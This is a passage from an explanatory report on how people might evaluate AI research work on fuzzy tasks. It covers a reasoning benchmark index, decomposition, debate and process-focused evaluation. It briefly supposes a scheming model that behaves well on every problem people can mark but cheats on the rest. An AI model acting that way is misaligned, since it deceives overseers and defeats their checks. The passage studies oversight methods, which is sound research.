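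The *Conceptual Reasoning Index*, by Cooper and colleagues, combines ACCoRD and LMCA with DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory that have correct answers.

| Benchmark | What counts towards the score | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Ratings of 1,461 arguments | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 567 consistency tests | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | 407 multiple-choice questions | 20% | About 100 |

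With these weights, the ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, on a scale where random guessing would score 0. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so most of the room for improvement was in the other two tests. Anthropic has released newer models since then.

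Opus 5 led this index but scored near chance on TASTE. TASTE may be too small and noisy to show what Opus 5 can do. Judging a stated argument may also be a different skill from judging the promise of a research project, in which case a high score on the index is little evidence of whether a model can direct research.

### Splitting the task

A grader can also divide a judgement she can't make into questions that she or someone else can answer, which researchers call *decomposition*. To assess Y, she might ask a traffic engineer whether the upstream junctions can handle another 600 vehicles an hour, ask the ambulance service how much time the detour would add, and check the sum herself. AI systems can help answer the smaller questions and, eventually, help choose them. Decomposition is one form of *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to extend people's ability to evaluate AI.

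Decomposition works only if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original and someone can combine the answers. The first condition does not always hold. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts of a fuzzy task will themselves be fuzzy. For example, estimating whether a model is scheming requires deciding how relevant an experiment on a different model is. They think decomposition can still help if each part is easier than the whole.

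Combining the answers is harder when the parts are uncertain and related. If the engineer and the ambulance service both relied on the same outdated map, their answers could both be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method handles this satisfactorily. They suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where some specialists draw networks of probabilities that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a network helps only with the dependencies that someone has thought of.

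The closest test in earlier sections is the RAND study by Dev and colleagues, in which LLM judges did worse when the researchers split a rubric into smaller criteria. The study tested one way to split and recombine grades, on answers that humans could understand, so it doesn't show that decomposition fails on harder tasks. But it is a warning that smaller questions don't automatically lead to better judgements.

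### Criticism and debate

In a *debate*, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. If Y's author has overlooked the junctions, the opponent will presumably point this out, so the judge can concentrate on that flaw instead of checking the whole plan. A critic that only looks for faults works similarly, but no second system responds to its criticisms.

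This assumes that the judge can recognise a real flaw once someone points it out, and that a false objection is harder to defend than a true one. Both assumptions are plausible for a mathematical proof, because one invalid step ruins it and the two sides can narrow their dispute to that step.

In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic kept the judge accurate for longer, which gives some support to these assumptions. But the experiment used mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell when the critic was misleading the judge.

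An assessment of whether a new model is safe rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and there may be no single step that decides the matter, so it is less like a proof. In the case of the ten papers, a good opponent would point out that they all rely on the same theory. The judge would then have to decide whether the theory has a 1% or a 10% chance of being wrong. Her choice changes the estimated risk almost tenfold, and debate was supposed to spare her this kind of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether debate works for such tasks.

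Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, because he sets a lower target. The first automated researchers only have to match the best human experts, and people should find it easier to judge work at that level than the work of a superintelligence. Some of the same difficulties would remain, since human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

### Judging the process behind the answer

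Few people who trust a physics textbook have checked its equations. They trust it because they know something about its authors, its reviewers and how such books are produced. Carlsmith calls this *process-focused* evaluation, as opposed to *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work itself.

Most real judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is judging partly the story and partly Bob, who the detective thinks couldn't have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager may trust her checks to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not faults the employee has deliberately hidden.

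People usually have some reason to think a colleague is trying to do good work. To get comparable evidence about an AI system, researchers can study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. If they can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3 after training it on level 2. They can also train a model to imitate an excellent researcher so closely that people can trust it wherever they would trust her. Finally, they can look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do, though this may only rule out certain kinds of deception.

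All of this assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2. A scheming model could behave well on every problem people can mark but cheat on the rest. Even with an honest model, the two steps may differ in kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model will learn to predict flawed tests. People can tell how well it designs new ones only if they can judge the designs.

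Good performance on fuzzy tasks such as writing is weaker evidence than it seems that skills carry over from mathematics or programming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly, so models may write well because of that training. TASTE provides more direct evidence, which is discouraging so far. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on practical tasks with clear outcomes, but both scored near chance at choosing between research proposals.

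Researchers can test any of these methods on problems that are hard for the grader but not for everyone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a task that experts can judge and measuring how much decomposition or debate improves the non-experts' verdicts. They also suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so that the answer is known but the model hasn't seen it. Carlsmith proposes having AI systems run many such experiments, starting with the parts of alignment research that people can check. If a method fails on these problems, developers have good reason not to rely on it for harder ones. Success is harder to interpret, because these tests include only problems that some human expert could judge.
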